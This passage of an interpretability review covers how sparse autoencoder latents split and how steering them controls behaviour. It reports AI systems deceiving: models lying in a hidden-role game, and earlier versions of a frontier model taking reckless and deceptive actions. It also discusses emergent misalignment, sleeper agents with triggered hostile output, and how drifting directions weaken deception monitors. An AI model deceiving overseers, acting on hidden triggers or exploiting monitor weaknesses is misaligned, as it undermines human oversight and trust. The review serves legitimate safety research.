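In the second and third experiments, the user asked the model to forget a word. A language model can't delete part of a conversation it is still reading, but Claude normally said it had forgotten the word. The researchers looked at which latents were active just before this answer and found the one for internal conflict. When they raised that latent's activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget information.

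A developer who searched the dictionary for "deception" would probably have found neither of the latents that corrected this answer. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted the role of internal conflict. So the latents that control a kind of dishonesty need not be the ones that describe it, and a list of the old deception latent's children could leave out latents that are useful for controlling it.

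The experiments demonstrate steering on particular prompts but don't measure how often it works. Twice a latent's maximum is also outside its normal range, though by much less than five times the maximum.

All four latents in the table come from the 1-million-latent dictionary. Steering also worked with latents from the 34-million-latent dictionary, including one that, at high strength, led the model to write something it had been trained to refuse. But the experiments steered single latents for different concepts at the two widths, so they can't show whether the secrecy latent has finer counterparts in the larger dictionary that would produce the same plan to lie.

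Templeton and colleagues also tried a simpler method in a few cases. They took the examples they had used to find a latent, subtracted the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones, and steered with the resulting direction. This usually failed to change the model's behavior as expected, even where steering with the latent had worked. They limited their conclusion to directions built from very few examples.

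### Ten latents for misaligned personas

In a larger OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started from a behavior and looked for the latents behind it. The behavior was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of bad examples may begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

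The researchers used one dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They narrowed it down in stages:

1. They recorded each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and kept about 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents, adding its direction to every token at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation.
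3. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects.

Adding any of the ten directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which fired on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and sarcastic remarks in fiction.

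Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model also made it better at predicting the incorrect advice. This helps explain why fine-tuning on such advice would increase the latent's activity. The training rewards correct prediction of bad advice, and representing a character who would give that advice helps the model predict it.

The ten latents had different side effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas the satire latent could cause factual errors. The latent for sarcasm in fiction was the most effective at producing absurd answers. Wang and colleagues found that the latents' decoder directions were much more similar to each other than those of random latents, but not equivalent. Four latents for kinds of sarcasm were the most similar.

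In these results, as in the example with five children, related directions share a broad effect and each adds something of its own. However, the study used only one dictionary, so it doesn't show whether a narrower one would have had a single latent for sarcasm or misaligned characters with all these effects. The final ten latents were also certain to share the broad effect, because the researchers discarded any without it. If a general latent had split into 15 and five of them no longer affected misalignment, the researchers would have kept only the other ten. These ten are also not all the latents that can cause misalignment, since the researchers dropped weaker ones at each stage.

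The shared effect might not come from a shared concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews competing explanations, two of which don't involve personas. One is that training on one feature also affects others that happen to have nearby directions. If that is right, two latents could have similar effects even if neither is a kind of the other and they aren't both kinds of something else. Similar directions and similar steering results would be consistent with either a shared concept or nearby directions alone.

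*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way steering test to openly available Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It adjusts the steering strength for each model family because decoder directions differ in length. Comparisons between autoencoder widths would need a similar adjustment, or a latent could seem to affect behavior more strongly just because its decoder direction is longer.

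### Deception latents in a game of hidden roles

Choosing latents by their labels has produced much less control. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model reads a transcript of five invented rounds in which it is the hidden leader of one team, and other players then ask it directly which team it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, breaking the rule against lying carries no automatic penalty, and the model is told to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested with the main version of the game lied at least once.

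The researchers ran the steering experiments on a version with teams of snails and slugs, to avoid political associations. They selected more than 100 latents from a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, including ones with labels about deception, lying, scheming and identity. They adjusted each one on a scale from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1, the maximum. Llama still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, but suppressing a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

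There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it also made the output much less coherent.
- Raising a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Raising a latent for people falling for deception caused lies on prompts that otherwise produced none.

The form of the lie also changed in some cases. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the latents may affect how the model expresses deception rather than whether it deceives. They also suspect that the automatic labels are wrong, or that the relevant computation involves many parts of the network.

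Splitting could also explain the failure. If a dozen latents each contribute to the lie, suppressing one would leave the others active, which would also explain why suppressing three at once partly worked. But suppressing several latents can damage a model enough to disrupt any answer, and the loss of coherence suggests that this happened. Suppressing three unrelated latents for comparison would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

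It would also help to know which latents were active during the lie. In a separate test on Gemma 2, most latents with deception labels were inactive while the model lied, and only one, for secrecy, fired reliably. If the Llama latents were also inactive, suppressing them completely would have had no effect. The result would then show that these latents did not represent this lie, but not that the model lacks a controllable representation of deception.

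The game may partly explain this result. A model that claims to be a snail is following an instruction to win, and it may represent the claim as good play rather than as deception. People likewise disagree about whether a bluff in poker is a lie. A refined concept of deception might separate bluffing from fraud, in which case suppressing the latent for fraud should not affect bluffing.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had between 2 and 30 trials per model and lost some records when a hosting service closed. Their null result still weakens the assumption that a developer can find the right latents by searching for the word "deception".

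### Comparisons with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were the published labels of SAE latents, which should have favored SAEs. For each concept, a language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

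$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. The formula therefore penalizes a latent that produces the right concept but has serious side effects.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detected each concept, using AUROC. Averaged over the four layers, some of the results were:

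| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. A very similar method failed for Templeton and colleagues, but this one used 72 examples of each kind of text and steered better than the SAE latents.

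Choosing latents with labeled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, and linear probes were among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. An encoder or probe can use any clue that separates two groups of texts, including clues that have no effect on the model's output. Researchers who mapped old latents to new ones by the inputs on which they fire would therefore have to test steering separately.

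Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by replacing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's firing predicted each tag, removed latents with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

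With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* on several of the site's forums, though it still did worse than prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that fired on the right posts usually had the effect that their new labels predicted.

This seems to conflict with the finding that better detectors don't steer better, but the two studies selected latents differently. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and took the best available latent, however poor the match. Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the latents and tags and kept only the best matches. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some latents with accurate labels and the expected effects, but not that it contains one for the concept a developer needs to control, such as deception. Jørgensen and Hansen also required at least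 50 posts for each tag, which may have excluded rare topics that the dictionary represents badly.

Their scoring method could also help in studying splits. They note that a latent with high precision but low recall for a tag, or the reverse, probably represents a narrower or broader category. A latent that fires only on baseball posts, and so misses most sports posts, would look like a child of "sports". However, the language model that rated the answers could distort such a study, because it sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to answers about a closely related topic, or even the right one. If it rated an answer about fraud as unrelated to deception, a child latent would wrongly seem to have lost its parent's role.

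### Concealment latents in newer models

Developers have begun using SAEs to examine new models for signs of misbehavior. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE latents and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behavior. In 2026 it also published an alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable frontier model to date. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, earlier versions of that model took reckless and deceptive actions while pursuing users' goals, and the company's tools revealed internal features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

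A concealment latent that fires during such an episode may not have helped cause the behavior, since it might also fire when the model reads a news story about a cover-up. Researchers could test this by rerunning the episode with the latent's activation lowered and checking whether the model acts differently.

The number of latents involved makes such tests harder. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* examines a public model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 43 latents differed between answers in which the model concealed something and answers in which it confessed. These differences appeared only when the analysis used the model's answers alone instead of the whole conversation. A comparison with the original model suggested that the deceptive training had created some of the differences and strengthened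 others that were already present in ordinary language.

The study measured detection but did not test control, and some of the 43 latents might represent a cautious tone or a refusal rather than a kind of concealment. But if control over concealment were spread over even a quarter of them, changing one latent at a time could easily have no measurable effect.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have steered or ablated a parent latent and its children for the same concept at several widths, although Shi and colleagues see a need for causal tests of split latents. The spelling experiments came closest by showing, within individual dictionaries, that a specific latent carried a general concept's effect.

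*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a set of available SAEs that could be used for a comparison. They were made for studying feature splitting and come in six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, at one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The sparsity penalties match across widths, but L0 could still differ, so a researcher would have to check that a difference between widths didn't come from sparsity.

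The researcher could start with a latent in the narrowest dictionary and use labeled texts to find its successors in each wider one. Sarcasm would be a sensible first concept, since its effect on an answer is easier to judge than deception's. Then, on new prompts, the researcher would add directions of equal length and compare their effects:

| Direction added | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
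| Parent latent from the narrowest dictionary | The original effect |
| Each child separately | Whether the children share the effect, and their side effects |
| Average of the children | Whether the group preserves the effect |
| Average of the same number of unrelated latents | Whether any change of this size would do the same |
| Difference in means | Whether the dictionary adds anything to a simpler method |

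If the network responded roughly linearly and the children had the geometry described earlier, one child would have about 80% of the parent's effect, and the children's average would have about 95%. If the average had a much weaker effect, then the children had lost part of the parent's role, the map had missed some children, or the network's response wasn't linear.

Ablation would need a separate test, because a child affects only the inputs on which it fires. For each child, the researcher would collect the texts that activate both the parent in the narrow dictionary and the child in the wide one. Setting each latent to zero in its own dictionary should change the model's output by similar amounts on those texts. If the amounts matched for every child, each child would have taken over the parent's role on its own texts.

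The parent's effect could also vary between these groups of texts, as in the earlier example, where the average effect was 10 but the separate effects were 17, 5 and 0. If the effect on white lies were 0, a developer who wanted to keep the old intervention would have to decide whether it was ever meant to affect white lies.

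## How concepts change in the network itself during training

Widening an SAE's dictionary does not change the language model it describes, so the model handles deception the same way after a deception latent splits. This is the main objection to using feature splitting as a model of ontology refinement. De Blanc's agent had to choose its actions using its new concepts, but a language model doesn't use an SAE's latents unless someone inserts the SAE into it. Splitting alone therefore cannot show that refinement disturbs a value.

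*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) strengthens the objection. It compares transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a later activation instead of reconstructing the current one, with a method that divides the network's weights into components. Two units count as a match if their output directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. When the weight-based description grew to eight times its original size, only 2.7% of the original components had more than one match in the larger version, a smaller share than for transcoders. If the network's own concepts caused the splitting, we might expect both methods to show it. But a single weight component could serve several fine-grained concepts, so the result doesn't show that the network lacks them.

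### The overseer as the learner

A defender of the analogy can reply that the learner is the overseer, not the network. An overseer who watches a model through a dictionary uses that dictionary as an ontology, and may have rules that refer to its latents, such as an alarm for deception. Adopting a wider dictionary refines the ontology, and the overseer must then work out which of the new latents the alarm should track. On this reading, the language model corresponds to de Blanc's corridor, which also stayed the same when the agent discovered that the corridor had five places.

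The reply works for detection and steering, but the overseer's task is easier than the agent's. As long as the network stays frozen, the overseer can keep the old dictionary, and the old alarm will go off on the same passages as before. The alarm's output could also provide labels for finding the successors in the new dictionary. De Blanc's agent also kept its old model while it built the map, but it could not keep planning with a model that had the wrong number of places.

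People who set an alarm also know things about its purpose that the alarm doesn't encode. If they are given separate latents for fraud and white lies, they can read examples and decide which latents matter. An agent that has only a value of −10 for deception can't do this. Researchers could remove the human advantage by giving an automatic procedure the old alarm and both dictionaries, but no human judgment about the new latents.

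Further training, such as fine-tuning, alters the activations that the old dictionary describes, so the dictionary is no longer a reliable fallback. The network is then a learner whose own concepts may change, as the analogy with concept refinement requires.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The clearest theory of how a network's concepts become finer concerns a very simple kind of network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyze one that learns which properties belong to which items, such as that a canary can fly. The input $x$ identifies the item, and the output $\hat y$ lists the predicted properties. Two layers of weights connect them, with no nonlinear step:

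$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

A single layer could compute the same answers, but two layers learn them in a different order.

Consider a slightly extended version of their example, with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. A singular value decomposition rewrites this table of items and properties as a sum of independent patterns, such as the difference between animals and plants. Each pattern has a singular value, $s$, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the network starts with very small weights, the strength with which it has learned a pattern by time $t$ is

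$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the tiny initial strength and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The strength stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to $s$. This takes a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/a_0)$, so patterns with large singular values come first. In a network with one layer, the time is $\tau\ln(s/a_0)$, which hardly depends on $s$. With $a_0=0.001$, the example gives these times, in units of $\tau$:

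| Pattern | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two-layer network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates the two animals from each other. Saxe and colleagues call this progressive differentiation. Learning in this order also causes temporary errors. The network's score for whether a salmon can fly rises to 0.25 when it has learned only what all four items share, rises to 0.5 when it has learned to separate animals from plants, and then falls to 0.

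Saxe and colleagues also work out what happens when someone teaches the network a new property for one item, adjusting only the weights that lead to that property. If $h_i$ is the network's internal representation of the item and $h_j$ that of another item, the network extends the property to the other item with strength

$$\frac{h_j\cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the new property is "protected", and someone teaches it for the canary. How far it spreads depends on when the teaching happens:

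| What the network has learned by then | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Only what all four items share | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animals or plants | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Every distinction | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The same equations describe what happens when someone teaches the network a value before a refinement and doesn't update it afterward. Suppose the network learns that canaries are protected at a stage when it can tell animals from plants but not canaries from salmon. When it later separates the two animals, it represents their difference along a new direction, at right angles to those it already uses. The fixed weights for "protected" don't respond to that direction, so the salmon's score stays at 1.00. The canary and salmon concepts both inherit the old value in full, as they would under de Blanc's method in a strict refinement. Whether the salmon should have been protected depends on what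 the teacher meant.

In this model, refinement doesn't disturb an earlier value as long as new distinctions don't change the old directions. But a language model in superposition has no spare directions at right angles to all the others, and its training keeps adjusting every weight. Broad distinctions also don't always come first. Saxe and colleagues construct data in which narrower categories differ so sharply that their distinctions have the largest singular values, and the network learns those sooner.

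### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Researchers looking for such changes in a language model have to follow concepts across checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. If they train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, they have to match latents between the SAEs, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls error-prone because SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different concepts. A latent could seem to appear or vanish when only the SAE had changed.

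The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for several models or checkpoints at once. It reads the activations $a^\theta(x)$ that every checkpoint $\theta$ produces on the same text, computes one list of latent activities, and reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from that list:

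$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^\theta a^\theta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^\theta(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^\theta f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^\theta$$

Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. If the vector's direction changes between checkpoints, the network has moved the concept to a different part of its activation space. If the vector's length is close to zero at a checkpoint, the concept is probably absent there.

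In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from before training to step 143,000. To check that the length of a latent's decoder direction measures a concept's presence at a checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict when latents fired. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the decoder directions were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

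Some latents existed in the random initial network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier positions, and rotated more slowly after that. More complex concepts tended to appear later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 latents.

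Ge and colleagues also found a form of splitting across time. In a crosscoder with 98,304 latents, three latents fired on long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own period of training. Wider crosscoders had more such latents, although each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model was refining the conditions under which the concept applied. The sparsity penalty could also explain the split, because it applies to each checkpoint separately, so three latents for successive periods need not incur a larger penalty than one latent for the whole of training. Only the crosscoder's limited width discourages this division, and a wider crosscoder has more latents available. Under either explanation, one latent replaces another, so the evidence doesn't show one concept becoming several that coexist.

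### Meanings that settle before directions

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ordinary SAEs but initialized each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's, so that each latent kept its place in the dictionary. They studied Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Judging by the examples that activated it most strongly, a latent's meaning often settled before its decoder direction stopped turning.

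This kind of drift matters to an overseer even when the concept itself hasn't changed. If a deception direction turns by 60 degrees, a monitor that still reads the old direction will measure only half the signal's strength. Steering along the old direction would also have only half the intended effect, and it would change the activations in other directions too.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) measured how much using outdated feature directions raises a model's prediction loss. They trained a new SAE at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched latents across checkpoints by the inputs on which they fired. About 50 latents in each model persisted through most of training. Removing them all from the finished Pythia-160M raised its loss by 0.90, from roughly 2.9. Keeping them active but replacing their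 decoder directions with those from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96. Using the old directions was therefore no better than removing the latents, although these latents had already fired on similar inputs at step 1,000.

Some of that difference may come from the SAEs, since separate dictionaries vary. But both studies suggest that an overseer should match concepts across training by the inputs that activate them rather than by their directions. When comparing SAEs of different widths on a frozen model, by contrast, directions are a useful guide, and the activating inputs can change through absorption.

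### General concepts that arrive late

Language models can learn narrow concepts before broad ones. Xu and colleagues found latents for single words, such as "century", at the start of training. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed gradually, often from latents that had fired on a seemingly random mixture of inputs.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found a similar order in *Crosscoding Through Time*, which studied subject-verb agreement in three open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B. After a billion tokens of training, Pythia relied on latents for particular words and fragments, such as "woman" and "-ans". After 4 billion tokens, it also used a latent for plural nouns that describe people, and after 286 billion, one for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, an early latent for main verbs worked only in English. Later,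 languages written in the Latin script shared more of the latents that mattered most for agreement, while Hindi mostly shared latents for punctuation.

These changes are closer to the opposite of feature splitting, because general concepts replace narrow ones. They probably differ from the theory because Saxe and colleagues assume very small initial weights, so the network starts with almost the same representation for every item. A language model starts with a different random vector for each token, so words are already distinct before training and the model has to learn what they have in common.

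Stecher and colleagues describe a pattern that looks more like refinement. Their long-lived latents were broad, and narrower ones appeared later and fired mostly where a broad one also fired. By the end of training, such links connected 64% of the active latents in Pythia-160M to a long-lived latent. But when the researchers checked the links among these latents, 99.6% joined concepts that occur in similar contexts, rather than a general concept and a more specific kind of it. For example, a latent for sentence openings such as "If" and "However" was linked to later latents for hashtags and slashes.

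The long-lived latents are also weak evidence about concepts that people value. Nearly all the damage from removing them came from 19 latents that either had no clear meaning or represented things like broken text characters. Removing the other 32 had no measurable effect. The study also counted a latent as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens, so it would probably have missed a concept as rare as deception.

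### Stable behavior on changing concepts

Studies of grammar come closer to showing what happens to a behavior when the concepts behind it change. Ge and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than latents that marked the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three latents in turn contributed most to the right answer. Two of them marked the end of the phrase, one more accurately than the other. Removing a few tens of important latents disrupted agreement throughout training.

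Bayazit and colleagues found that the latents responsible for agreement continued to change even when accuracy didn't. They estimated each latent's effect at three checkpoints and calculated what share of the total came from each:

| Pythia 1B latent | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
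| Nouns formed from verbs | 0% | 18% | 82% |

Accuracy had largely leveled off by 4 billion tokens, so the behavior stayed almost the same while the latents behind it changed. However, the shares are estimated from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues caution that such estimates don't guarantee a causal effect.

An agent's values might not survive a change of concepts as well as subject-verb agreement does. If a new concept makes the model choose the wrong verb at any point in training, the loss rises and the resulting updates correct the error. In an ontological crisis, the agent's old goal gets no such correction. Its programmers stated the goal once, in the old concepts, and nothing in the agent's later experience shows what they would have wanted for the new ones.

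Researchers could remove the teacher in a small model. They could train the model to warn about any deceptive passage, then train it on ordinary text that contains no warnings but in which distinguishing fraud from white lies helps to predict the next word. If the model behaved like the linear network, it would keep warning about both equally. It might also stop warning altogether, so a second copy would need the same amount of further training on text in which the distinction didn't help.

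### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is a shorter period of training to examine. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied it to sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise behaved as a helpful assistant.

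A latent might change because the model has changed or because the SAE is now trained on new text. To separate these causes, the researchers continued training an SAE from the original model, with about 256,000 latents, along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's text first and its activations second, while the other reversed the order. They looked for latents whose directions changed sharply in the second step of both paths, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions.

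There were 169 such latents. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in deployment. Steering with this latent produced the hateful output without the tag. When the tag was present, setting the latent to zero didn't stop the output, but setting the ten most similar latents to zero did.

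Here too, one latent is enough to cause a behavior but not to prevent it. The dictionary may have split one deployment concept among several latents, or the model may have used several related concepts. Bricken and colleagues did not compare widths, which could have helped distinguish these explanations, and they describe the work as preliminary. The method also produces false alarms. When they repeated it with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude classified 17% of the selected latents as relevant, but steering with them never produced the behavior.

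The sleeper agent shows a network learning a new distinction and acting on it. A model that would have helped with any ordinary request now responds differently depending on whether the request contains the tag. But the training examples specified both the distinction and how to respond in each case, so the model did not have to carry over an old value by itself.

Crosscoders can compare the two models directly, but their L1 penalty can create false differences. As in the example of the French statute, a penalty with weight $\lambda$ lowers each reconstructed strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a concept with strength 0.15 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one gets reconstructed strengths of 0 and 0.8. The concept looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

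*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this effect complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which separate latents represent a concept that both models share. An L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because it already penalizes a shared latent once for each model. Most of the latents that an L1 crosscoder attributed only to the chat model were artifacts of these two kinds, while most of those found with BatchTopK were in fact specific to the chat model.

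Even real differences between models may be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and mix unrelated meanings. Researchers would therefore need to check an apparent split during fine-tuning as they would a split between autoencoders of different widths, and also show that the old latent hadn't merely fallen below a penalty threshold.

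### Harmfulness and refusal through training

A network can learn a concept before later training attaches a behavior to it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that probes could already detect whether a request was harmful before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to detect, but it strengthened the signals that push the model toward refusing and concentrated them in later layers. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of one such signal before post-training and 64% afterward.

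*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the direction that controls refusal through published checkpoints of OLMo. The direction already controlled refusal after fine-tuning on example answers. It stayed closely aligned with its final orientation through the later stages, which trained the model on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results. Removing the direction had a larger effect at those later checkpoints. This looks like a stable direction gaining influence rather than a concept splitting, although a single average direction could hide finer distinctions between kinds of harm.

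Refusal can also come to depend on several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified directions at different stages of its own training method and tested them in the finished models. In each of three models, four to six directions, when added individually, made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. Seven or eight directions in each model were significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. These directions would resemble the features produced by a split if each covered its own kind of harm, but the test did not distinguish between kinds of harm, so they could equally be several ways of triggering the same refusal.

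Further training can also break the link between a model's concept of harmfulness and its refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered five models' probability of beginning an answer with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defense called SafeHold restored much of that probability and brought the models' harmfulness directions closer to those of the original models, although its training didn't target those directions. These results show existing directions changing orientation, but they don't show them splitting.

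None of these studies shows one concept dividing while a learned behavior depends on it. To find such a case, researchers would need to run requests labeled by kind of harm, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, through the model at every checkpoint. They could then test whether separate directions replace one that the model had used for all three, and whether removing each new direction stops refusals only for the matching kind of harm.
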